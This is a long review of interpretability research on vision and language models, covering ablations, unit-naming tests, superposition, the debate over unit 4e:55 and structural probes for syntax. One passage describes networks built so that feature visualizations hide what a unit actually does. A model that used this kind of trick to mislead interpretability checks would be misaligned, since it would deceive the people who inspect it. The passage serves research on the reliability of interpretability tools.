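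In the smallest MambaVision, the real and shuffled changes had almost the same effect on accuracy, with a difference between −0.044 and +0.016 points when averaged over blocks. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real ablation was worse by up to 4.2 points, so the test can detect lost information. Removing single blocks from MambaVision also did little damage, at most 0.34 points on average across the three model sizes, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 in the two attention-only networks. Removing all blocks of one type together lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate losses, far more than shuffled changes to the same blocks did. Redundancy therefore affects blocks as well as single units.

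Like the shuffling of the binding signal in DINOv2, the ski-resort experiment has no control that disturbs the network by the same amount, but the size of the disturbance alone can't easily explain its results. A general disturbance should harm recognition of many scenes, whereas removing the 20 units nearly abolished recognition of ski resorts and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points.

### Causal tests in 2025 and 2026

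Recent work looks for better ways to choose which units to remove. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, ranked the channels of a ResNet-50 by their contribution to the output. In its simplest form, the contribution of a unit with activation *h* to a class score *S* is

h · ∂S/∂h

If a unit has an activation of 5 and the class score falls by 0.2 for each increase of 1 in that activation, the unit's contribution is 5 × −0.2 = −1. Ranking units by activation would put it near the top even though it lowers the class score. Melander and colleagues used a more stable version of this measure that averages the gradient over several steps, and trained a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together.

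When Melander and colleagues removed 2% of the channels, chosen in this way for the class "black widow", accuracy on black widows fell greatly and other classes were largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could classify black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they needed to remove fewer channels to stop the network from recognizing a class when they chose channels by contribution rather than activation. How strongly a channel responds to a class is thus a useful but imperfect guide to whether the network needs it to recognize that class.

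Two other studies intervened on selective units and got opposite results. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) examines Topo-Omni, a model whose units cluster by preference, as neurons do in the brain. Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces specifically impaired face recognition, and activating face units biased the model towards detecting faces regardless of the input. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026), the units were selective for speckle, a grainy image noise. Their responses closely followed the noise, but restoring those responses did not improve the network's reconstruction of the picture.

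Żukowska et al. (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, test connections between components of vision transformers instead of single units. They cut the object out of a picture and fill the gap with plausible background. They then run the network on the altered picture, but give the connections under test their values from the original. If the original answer returns, those connections are enough to produce it. The other connections take their values from a realistic picture, which avoids some of the problems with setting them to zero.

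The effects of single features from sparse autoencoders have proved harder to isolate. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blurred the regions of aircraft photographs where selected features were active, which weakened the classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did. But the paper concludes that individual features are not necessarily decisive, and its test altered the photographs rather than removing features from the network.

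Changing the picture can also show what activates a unit. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove volcanoes or steam trains from photographs, the activations of the units named after them dropped almost to zero. This supports the names given to the units, but it does not test whether the classifier uses them.

In a transformer, a feature may also be activated by patches other than the ones where it is active, because attention moves information between patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) started with a blank image and added patches of the original one by one, measuring how quickly a feature's activation returned. It returned much faster when patches were added in order of their estimated influence on the feature than when they were added in order of how active the feature had been at each patch.

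## How far the name given to a unit can be trusted

Ablation can show that a classifier depends on a unit, but not whether the unit's name is correct. In the ski-resort experiment, accuracy would have fallen by the same amount if Bau and colleagues had given the snow and tree units the wrong names. A name implies how the unit will respond to pictures nobody has tried yet, so researchers can test it by asking people to predict those responses from the name.

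### Predicting a unit's response

Borowski and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on InceptionV1, the network with the car and dog-head circuits, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied reference images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. The references were either photographs or feature visualizations, which are images synthesized to activate a unit as strongly as possible.

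| Reference images | Full set | One image |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 82% | 65% |
| Photographs | 92% | 73% |

If participants either knew the answer or guessed, 82% correct means that they knew it in 64% of trials, and 92% means that they knew it in 84%. Experts and lay people both did better with the photographs in most layers, for both hand-picked and randomly chosen units. Participants were also faster and more confident with the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline.

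The test is lenient in one respect, because both new photographs come from the extremes of the unit's range. Someone who passes it may still be unable to predict how the unit responds to an ordinary picture. For example, the names that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested did well against control pictures but correlated only weakly with activation.

People can also pass the test without finding a single meaning for the unit. If the references show cats and car fronts and one of the new photographs shows a cat, people can easily choose it without knowing what cats and cars have in common. A high score therefore shows that a unit is predictable, but not that it detects only one thing.

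In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test to nine networks, collecting more than 120,000 responses on 767 units. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) to recent designs and versions of CLIP. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to predict, and units in the newest networks seemed somewhat harder to predict than those in older ones. The networks differ in many ways at once, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible, but it does make it unlikely that units become easier to understand simply because networks grow.

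The study also released its participants' responses so that others could build automatic measures. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel published one that needs no human judges and agrees well with the human scores. They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models and found that models with higher classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units. The measure is lenient in the same way as the human test, since it also estimates whether someone could tell strongly activating pictures from weakly activating ones.

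### Synthesized images can mislead

The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* explains how to make these images. The process starts from random noise, *x*, and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation *a*:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the size of each step. The method can target a unit at one position or the average of its whole activation map. Without extra constraints, it tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person. The method therefore needs constraints, and the final picture reflects them as well as the unit.

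It also gives information about only one point in an enormous space of possible images. Geirhos, who led the work on texture bias, and his colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) how little that point can reveal about the rest. They built networks in which a unit's visualization had nothing to do with how the unit responded to photographs. In outline, the manipulated unit computes

a(x) = c(x) · u(x) + (1 − c(x)) · g(x)

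Here *u* is the unit's ordinary response, and *g* responds to a pattern the researchers choose. The switch *c* is close to 1 for photographs and close to 0 for the kind of image produced during synthesis. The unit therefore behaves as before on photographs, but during synthesis only *g* matters, and the process produces the chosen pattern. A small network can serve as the switch because synthesized images look so different from photographs that they are easy to tell apart.

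A milder form of the problem can occur in a network that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues compared how an ordinary InceptionV1 processed photographs of a class and images synthesized for the same class. The two kinds of image produced quite different activations through much of the network, even though both ended in a strong response for the class. They also proved that the maximum of a function reveals little about its other values unless the function is already known to be very simple, for example linear.

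Visualizations are still useful, since 82% is well above chance. But a synthesized image is weak evidence when it is the main reason for ruling something out, as it was in the best-known case of a unit that seemed to have several unrelated meanings.

### A unit for cat faces and car fronts

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described channel 55 of InceptionV1's mixed4e layer (4e:55) as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They called such units polysemantic because each responds to several unrelated things. They considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle feature, but rejected the idea because the synthesized images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

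Polysemantic units make circuits harder to interpret. If 4e:55 has a positive weight to a unit in the next layer, that weight could carry evidence for a cat, a car or both.

Superposition is the main explanation for why training would produce such units. It is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. If feature *i* has strength *fᵢ* and a direction *dᵢ* of length 1, the layer's activations are x = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ. A later unit can read feature *j* by taking the product

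dⱼ · x = fⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The last sum is interference from other features. It stays small if the directions are nearly perpendicular or if few features are active at once.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with five concepts in two neurons. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only "dog" is active, with a strength of 1, the reading for "dog" is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31, and the others are negative, so a cut-off of 0.5 correctly picks out "dog". If "dog" and "heart" are active together, with "apple" between them on the circle, their readings fall to 0.19 each and the reading for "apple" is 0.62, so the same cut-off wrongly picks out only "apple".

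A layer with more units has room for many more nearly orthogonal directions. With 800 units, two random directions typically have an overlap of only about 0.035. Superposition therefore causes little interference when features rarely occur together, and few photographs contain both a cat's face and the front of a car. On this account, features that share a unit need not have anything else in common, so knowing that a unit responds to cats doesn't help predict what else activates it.

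Olah and colleagues supported the hypothesis with the circuit that begins at the car detector in mixed4c. In the next layer, the car unit has strong positive weights to several units that respond mainly to dogs. The network already had a fairly pure car unit before the signal was spread over these dog units, so the mixture is hard to explain as a simple failure to tell cars from dogs. They took it as a sign that mixing saves units, because later layers can recover the car from the combination as long as no dog is present.

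The car signal entering dog units shows that those units respond to both cars and dogs. The circuit is evidence of superposition only if some later unit recovers the car signal, using weights that pick out the car's particular combination and cancel the dogs.

### What sparse autoencoders found in InceptionV1

If features overlap in the units, a sparse autoencoder might separate them by describing activations with a large dictionary of directions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tried this on the network's first five layers, using dictionaries with two to eight times as many entries as the layer or branch had units. To avoid being misled by the strongest responses, she looked at images from ten ranges of activation for each feature.

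Some dictionary entries were easier to describe than the units that contributed to them. Researchers had been unable to classify unit 44 in an early layer. The autoencoder divided its activity among entries for brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. In the layer mixed3b, the autoencoder split a unit for boundaries with fur on one side into an entry for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries.

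The most detailed case is the family of curve detectors in Mixed3b. Each unit detects curves at a different orientation, but some orientations have no unit. Gorton tested units and dictionary entries on artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some entries closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to the orientations that had no unit. This suggests that a list of single units doesn't cover everything a layer represents, since the layer as a whole distinguishes orientations for which it has no dedicated unit.

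Unit 359 of the same layer responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three entries, one for each curve and another for both. Gorton suspected that the entry for both was an error, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double-curve entry weakened and the two single-curve entries grew. This supports her suspicion, but a stronger penalty might also make the autoencoder split a combination that the network uses as a single feature. Checking whether later units weight the two curves differently would help decide between these explanations.

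Even a clean split would not show that unit 359 mixes unrelated things, because both of its preferred patterns are curves. Gorton presents her results as examples rather than a systematic test, and they cover layers much earlier than the one containing 4e:55. Her main autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b each covered only one branch of the layer, and later experiments showed that features spread across branches more than she had expected. Other work has found that common summary scores for sparse autoencoders fail to separate learned features from artifacts that also appear in networks with random weights. Inspecting features one at a time, as Gorton did, is a sensible response to that problem, but it limits how many features anyone can check.

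### The V-shape reading

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that he and his colleagues had misread unit 4e:55. He argues that units group related things and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. It also covers language models, but most of its detailed case against the older evidence comes from vision.

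Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes a researcher who had looked at the grid of cat and car pictures for unit 4e:55 hundreds of times. When he finally asked what single thing the pictures might show, he decided almost at once that the unit was a V-shape neuron. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames to the list of things it responds to.

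Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the revised version says that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than calling it a V-shape neuron instead of a cat-and-car neuron. A pure V detector should respond just as well to a V drawn on paper, whereas a cat-and-car unit with a shared shape may also need fur, headlights or other details. The revised version fits better with the eyes and whiskers in the synthesized images.

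The V shape is one case of a wider claim. Cammarata counts more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and to his knowledge nobody had noticed them. The methods for naming units may partly explain why. Broden, the labelled collection behind Network Dissection, has no category for poses or outlines, so the method could only name a unit for "something pointing left" after an object that often points left in the pictures, or leave it unnamed. Cammarata advises trying to describe a unit without using groups of nouns.

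Pose units would also change how to interpret the car and dog circuit. If the supposed dog units respond to an object in a certain pose, it makes sense for both the car unit and dog-head units to feed them. Cammarata writes that no later unit reads out the combination of dog units in which the car was supposed to be hidden, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind. If he is right about the missing readout, this example is no longer convincing. The absence of other published examples is weaker evidence, because finding one takes a lot of work and few people have tried.

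### A retrained InceptionV1

The essay's largest vision result concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable units. He blames the architecture, which made the late layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He then trained a version of the same size on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99% to 100% of the units in the new version's last layer are easy to interpret.

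InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 channels and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so there is room for roughly one unit per class. A unit that responds to a single class is easy to name, and in a layer this size classes don't have to share units. A clean last layer therefore fits the superposition hypothesis almost as well as it fits Cammarata's, although it does show that the original mixed units weren't inevitable.

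The smaller versions are better evidence because the two accounts differ most there. ImageNet pictures mostly show one main object, so the classes rarely occur together, and this is the condition under which unrelated features can share units with the least interference. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of units, a small network should have single units that respond to both cars and, say, mushrooms. Cammarata trained networks across a 300-fold range in size and reports that they were broadly legible throughout. Units in the smaller networks covered coarser groups of related things, such as many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate units for specific kinds.

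Researchers could measure this without writing any descriptions by using WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes. WordNet arranges the classes in a tree, so the distance between any two is easy to calculate. For each unit, researchers could compare the average distance between the classes that activate it most with the average between randomly chosen classes. Under coarse grouping, the first average should be much shorter at every network size, whereas under superposition it should approach the random average as the network shrinks. WordNet's tree would miss similarities of shape or pose, so the test would be hard for Cammarata's account to pass, and a pass would be stronger evidence for it.

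The 99% figure also seems at odds with *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, where newer designs did worse than older ones. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict units' responses from pictures, and compared existing networks that differed in many respects, whereas Cammarata judged whether units were easy to interpret, and changed the architecture of one network. Running the prediction test on the old and new InceptionV1 would show whether the improvement holds when the person judging a unit did not write its description.

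Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, and its deep layers again came out messy. He followed the least legible units during training and reports that they spread from an initial meaning to neighbouring ones, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. A unit might begin with one kind of object, extend to others that look similar, and end up covering a range that seems arbitrary to someone who sees only the final network. In this view, the units are hard to read because learning went wrong in the late layers, and better architecture largely fixes the problem.

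That explanation does not make the units' names accurate. A unit that grew from cats to foxes and then to pointed flames still responds to flames, so anyone who called it a cat unit would be wrong about the flames. Cammarata suggests treating such a unit as having a few grouped meanings. In practice this gives much the same list of meanings as calling the unit polysemantic, but the next meaning added should resemble those already listed if the unit formed by recursive generalization, whereas it could be anything under superposition.

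### Can a broad enough description fit anything?

People are good at finding something that pictures have in common, and a broad enough description will fit almost any set. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pictures activate a unit strongly. "Cat face or car front" fits 50 pictures, including 8 of the 10, while "V shape" fits 400, including all 10. The narrow description predicts the unit's response better, because 16% of the pictures it fits activate the unit strongly, compared with 2.5% for the broad one.

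If 40% of pictures contain a V, the chance that 10 random ones all do is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Finding a V in all 10 would therefore be strong evidence if someone had proposed the V before looking. But a person who looks first can choose among many descriptions. With 10,000 descriptions that each fit an independent 40% of pictures, about one would fit all 10 by luck.

The idea of outward growth has a similar weakness, because almost any two things can be joined by a chain of small steps. A cat resembles a fox, a fox's face resembles a pointed flame, the flame has the outline of a bullet train's nose, and the train resembles a car. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training can help test such an explanation by showing whether the steps occurred in that order. A stronger test would be to predict the next step from one copy and check the prediction in a later one.

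Superposition can be equally hard to refute. A critic can add pool tables, flames and bullet trains to the list of things that happen to share 4e:55 and call the unit more mixed. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata lists five reasons why a unit might look polysemantic: bad tools, bad explanations made with them, bad learning, recursive generalization and superposition. Anyone who wants to avoid superposition can usually attribute a puzzling unit to one of the other four. Both sides need to commit in advance to what the unit will respond to.

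A direct test would use pictures on which the accounts disagree. The table gives the responses that each would predict for 4e:55.

| New picture | V-shape unit | Arbitrary mixture of cats and cars | Cat-and-car unit with a shared V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with a pointed face | High | High | High |
| Cat with a round face | Low | High | Reduced |
| Plain V on a blank background | High | Low | Reduced |
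| Round snail shell | Low | Low | Low |

Images of round-faced cats and plain Vs can distinguish a unit that detects cats from one that detects pointed shapes, but images of pointed cats and snail shells can't. An image editor could make the comparison stricter by rounding the outline of a cat's face while leaving the eyes, fur and whiskers unchanged, or by sharpening the outline of a car that had not activated the unit.

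According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit does not respond to a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. The lack of response to the shell is consistent with every account in the table. The dobermann is harder to explain if the unit detects a V, because breeders describe the dog's head as a blunt wedge. If a frontal picture of a dobermann does not activate the unit, either the V has to be sharper than a casual observer would expect or something else about cats and cars also matters. The V-shaped flames are evidence against a unit limited to cats and cars, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether they activate it nearly as strongly as cats do. Cats' legs, which appeared in the 2020 description, are the hardest item to explain as a V, and a complete account has to explain them too.

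*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* took neuroscientists' methods for testing shape preferences in V4, a visual area of the brain, and applied them to units in AlexNet. Many V4 neurons respond to a certain curvature at a certain place on an object's boundary, such as a sharp point at the bottom. The study tested whether AlexNet's units have similar preferences and keep them when the shape moves. The claim that 4e:55 detects a V is also about shape preference. Measuring the unit's response as a point is gradually blunted or turned upside down would show exactly what "V" means here.

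Researchers also need to choose the test pictures carefully. Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* quotes the neuroscientist Binxu Wang, who warns that calling something a "cat neuron" can be a trap because people choose the pictures. She and Carlos Ponce instead used neurons' responses to guide an image generator. The warning also applies to someone who expects Vs and searches for pointed objects. A fair search would also include pictures picked at random from each range of activation, as Gorton's did.

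We can use the car and dog circuit to test whether the supposed dog units are really pose units. If a unit that responds to dogs facing left is a pose unit, it should also respond more to cars facing left than to cars facing right, and units that prefer dogs facing right should show the reverse. If the network instead used superposition to put the car signal in whichever units had spare capacity, a unit's preferred direction for cars should have no consistent relation to its preferred direction for dogs.

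Studies should also control for people's ability to find themes in unrelated pictures. One could mix half of the top pictures from each of two unrelated units, present the mixture as a single unit, and ask people or a language model for one description of it. If they succeed as often as with real units, a successful description is little evidence for a unit's name. Another control is to ask for descriptions of the pictures that most strongly activate random combinations of units, such as those Bau and colleagues made with random rotations. These combinations matched far fewer named concepts in their experiments, but a person or model free to answer "V shape" could find themes that are missing from a fixed list of concepts.

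Even a good description of what activates 4e:55 doesn't show how the network uses it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge language-model neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. Doing the same for 4e:55 would mean following its weights into later layers. If units for foxes, bullet trains and other pointed things all use its output, the V has a role in the network's calculations. If its output mainly affects units for cats and cars, the old name describes its role better, even if a V explains why it responds to both.

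*Curve Detectors* shows how much work it takes to support a name well. It studies a single family of units, which its researchers had found in every vision model they explored in detail. Those units have gone through all seven kinds of test that *Zoom In* describes. Curves are easier to study than poses because their angle and radius can be varied precisely. Even so, a list of photographs is weaker evidence than those tests, however well it fits a V.

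### The companion paper and the company's interest

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion paper promised in the essay, appeared on 10 November 2026. It studies a language model, so its main results don't test the V shape, the pose units or the retrained InceptionV1. But its methods address some of the same objections, by using descriptions of neurons to predict activations and by comparing neurons with random directions. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which makes the test lenient, much like the choice between extremes in the experiments of Borowski and colleagues.

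The paper also makes a more cautious claim than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that most have either a single group of functions or one that clearly dominates. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had objected that the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Testing descriptions by how well they predict partly answers his objection, because one that is too loose will predict badly when the comparison is hard enough.

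Cammarata and everyone who wrote the companion paper work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, and the claim that networks are easy to understand is good for its business. IBTimes UK gives its February 2026 valuation as $1.25 billion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Cammarata is also withdrawing a well-known claim of his own, which people seldom do lightly. His motives matter less here than in most disputes, because the original InceptionV1 is public and anyone can test how unit 4e:55 responds to a picture of a round-faced cat.

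## Grammatical structure in language models trained without grammar labels

A language model learns by predicting missing words, much as MAE learns by filling in hidden patches. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food" to explain why this training might reward learning grammar. The words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef is the one without food. A model that linked "was" to "store" would predict that the chef tries another shop, when the chef is more likely to buy ingredients and go back to the restaurant.

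Linguists record such links in a dependency tree. Every word except the root, usually the main verb, attaches to one other word, its head, with a label for the relation, such as subject or object. A word and everything attached below it form a phrase. The Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with human-annotated structure, is the closest equivalent in text to a set of segmentation masks. Manning, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision*, examined how much of this structure a network learns just from predicting masked words.

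### Trees as distances between words

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's word vectors contain whole trees. They measured the distance between two words in a tree by the number of links on the path between them, and looked for a matrix *B* such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

Here *hᵢ* is the model's vector for word *i* in its sentence, and *d* is the distance in the annotated tree. Training changes only *B*, to make the average difference between the two sides small over all pairs of words. The same *B* is used for every sentence.

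In the sentence "Dogs near cats bark loudly", the tree links "bark" to "dogs" and to "loudly", "dogs" to "near", and "near" to "cats". "Cats" is next to "bark" in the sentence but three links away in the tree. An ideal probe could place the words as follows, with one axis for each link.

| Word | Position after applying B | Links from "bark" |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| near | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
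| cats | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| bark | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| loudly | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The squared distance between any two words now equals the number of links between them. "Cats" and "loudly", for example, differ in all four numbers and are four links apart. Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and the reason may be that plain distances cannot match every tree. If a verb has three dependents, each is one link from the verb and two links from each of the others. With plain distances, every pair of dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three points.

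Real predictions are inexact, so the method builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. It starts with the closest pair and keeps adding the next closest, skipping pairs that are already connected. If the smallest predicted distances are 0.8 for bark–loudly, 0.9 for near–cats, 1.2 for dogs–near, 1.4 for dogs–bark and 1.8 for cats–bark, the first four links connect all the words and form the correct tree. If the prediction for cats–bark were 1.3, that link would replace dogs–bark, and the score would be three links out of four, or 75%. Linking each word to the next would give the same tree, so the scores mean little without baselines.

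A second probe finds the root of the tree. It uses another matrix, trained so that the squared length of a word's vector, after multiplication by the matrix, approximates the word's depth in the tree. The last column of the example shows these squared lengths. The table gives the results for BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words, and ELMo, an older recurrent network.

| Word vectors | Links found | Root found |
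|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| ELMo's input vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| Average of input vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| No vectors, each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |

An untrained layer of the same size reaches 59.8%, so training accounts for about 17 of ELMo's 77 points. The table has no untrained BERT, so part of BERT's larger lead may come from its architecture. The trees also fit in a small part of the vectors. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers, but letting *B* produce more than 64 or 128 brought no improvement.

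The link score does not indicate the type or direction of each relation. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the probe to cover both.

### Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

Some of BERT's attention heads link grammatically related words, much as DINO's attention maps outline objects. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested all 144 heads of BERT-base without training anything. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention and checked whether the annotated syntax tree linked the two. They compared the heads with the best fixed-position rule for each grammatical relation. For direct objects, that rule picks the word two places to the left as the verb, which is correct for "cake" in "ate the cake".

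| Relation | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the") and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Choosing the best of 144 heads requires grammar annotations, just as choosing DINO's best head required masks. Selecting the best head can't explain a 47-point lead for direct objects, but a 0.2-point lead for noun modifiers is too small to be evidence of a specialized head. No single head comes close to recovering the whole syntax tree.

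A probe that combined all the attention heads, using ordinary word vectors to weight them, found the correct head word 77% of the time. A probe that used only word vectors and the distances between words reached 58%, and the combined probe reached 30% on a BERT with mostly random weights. As with the units in Net2Vec, a combination of heads captures much more than the best single head.

Some of BERT's attention also resembles the artifacts in vision transformers. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. In the head for direct objects, words that are not nouns mostly attend to this token. Clark and colleagues suggest that heads attend to it when the relation they detect is absent, since small changes to this attention hardly affect the output. The artifact patches in images seem to store information about the whole image, but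 Clark and colleagues doubt that the separator token does the same for the passage.

Other evidence for such heads is weaker. The 2020 review *A Primer in BERTology* describes a study in which BERT's attention weights were close to uniform and did not strongly link related words.

### Whether the probe learns the grammar itself

A probe trained on thousands of annotated sentences might learn to parse them itself, using the model's vectors only to identify the words. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) notes that a syntactic probe differs from an ordinary parser mainly in what the researcher wants from it. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), a simple parser with the same number of parameters as the structural probe found 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English, though the probe did better on another measure. The score therefore depends on the training method as well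 as the model's vectors.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For a task such as labelling parts of speech, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. This use of the term is unrelated to the selectivity of units for classes.

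The control for links between words randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer. A bilinear probe multiplies two words' vectors together, like the probe for patches on the same object.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
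| Parts of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Links | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the linear probe did as well as the more complex one while memorizing much less, so its accuracy is better evidence about ELMo. For links, even the bilinear probe learned most of the random rules, so an accuracy of 89% shows little by itself. Adding dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7.

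Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe, but its baselines address the same objection, that a probe may learn the task itself. If the structural probe could learn to parse from the identity of the words alone, it should have recovered more than 26.8% of the links from ELMo's input vectors. Those vectors also lack word order, so the 59.8% recovered from the untrained layer is the fairer comparison.

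Control tasks have their own weakness, because the probe has to identify each word from the model's vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe tested, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang found a related problem when comparing ELMo's layers. Parts of speech were slightly easier to read from the first layer than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because words are easier to identify from the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors actually encode a property, which is reasonable only if differences in how easily words can be identified are taken into account.

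### Longer sentences and larger models

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) applied the structural probe and its polar extension to BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes were far more accurate than baselines that used word distance or the raw vectors, but they were strongly biased towards nearby words. Separating a subject from its verb by a few adverbs lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. For words ten links deep in the syntax tree, the probes did no better than distances between the raw vectors.

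When a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest this may happen because most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, because the model stores grammar in a form that a linear map distorts, or because the model itself represents the sentence wrongly. The error was less common in BERT, whose attention runs in both directions.

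Word predictability made little difference, so Diego-Simón and colleagues expect probes to work better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested sentences. But they also cite earlier evidence that probes do not generalize to "Jabberwocky" sentences, which combine invented words with real grammar. The two findings are compatible if a model can process an unlikely noun better than a word it has no information about.

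Average scores also hide differences between relations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for 42 relations in five models, from BERT-base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probe recovered objects better than subjects and did worst on some links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". In BERT-base, three properties explained 74% of the variation between relations: the average distance between the words (on a logarithmic scale), the spread of those distances, and how varied the head words were. The other models showed similar effects, but a model trained on sentences with shuffled words did not.

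More varied head words lowered accuracy. Vigneaux and colleagues see this as a limit on abstraction, because a fully abstract representation of "object of" should work equally well for every verb. The effect of distance resembles Singal's result for image patches, where a probe often failed to group distant patches of the same object. In both cases, the probe may have caused part of the decline.

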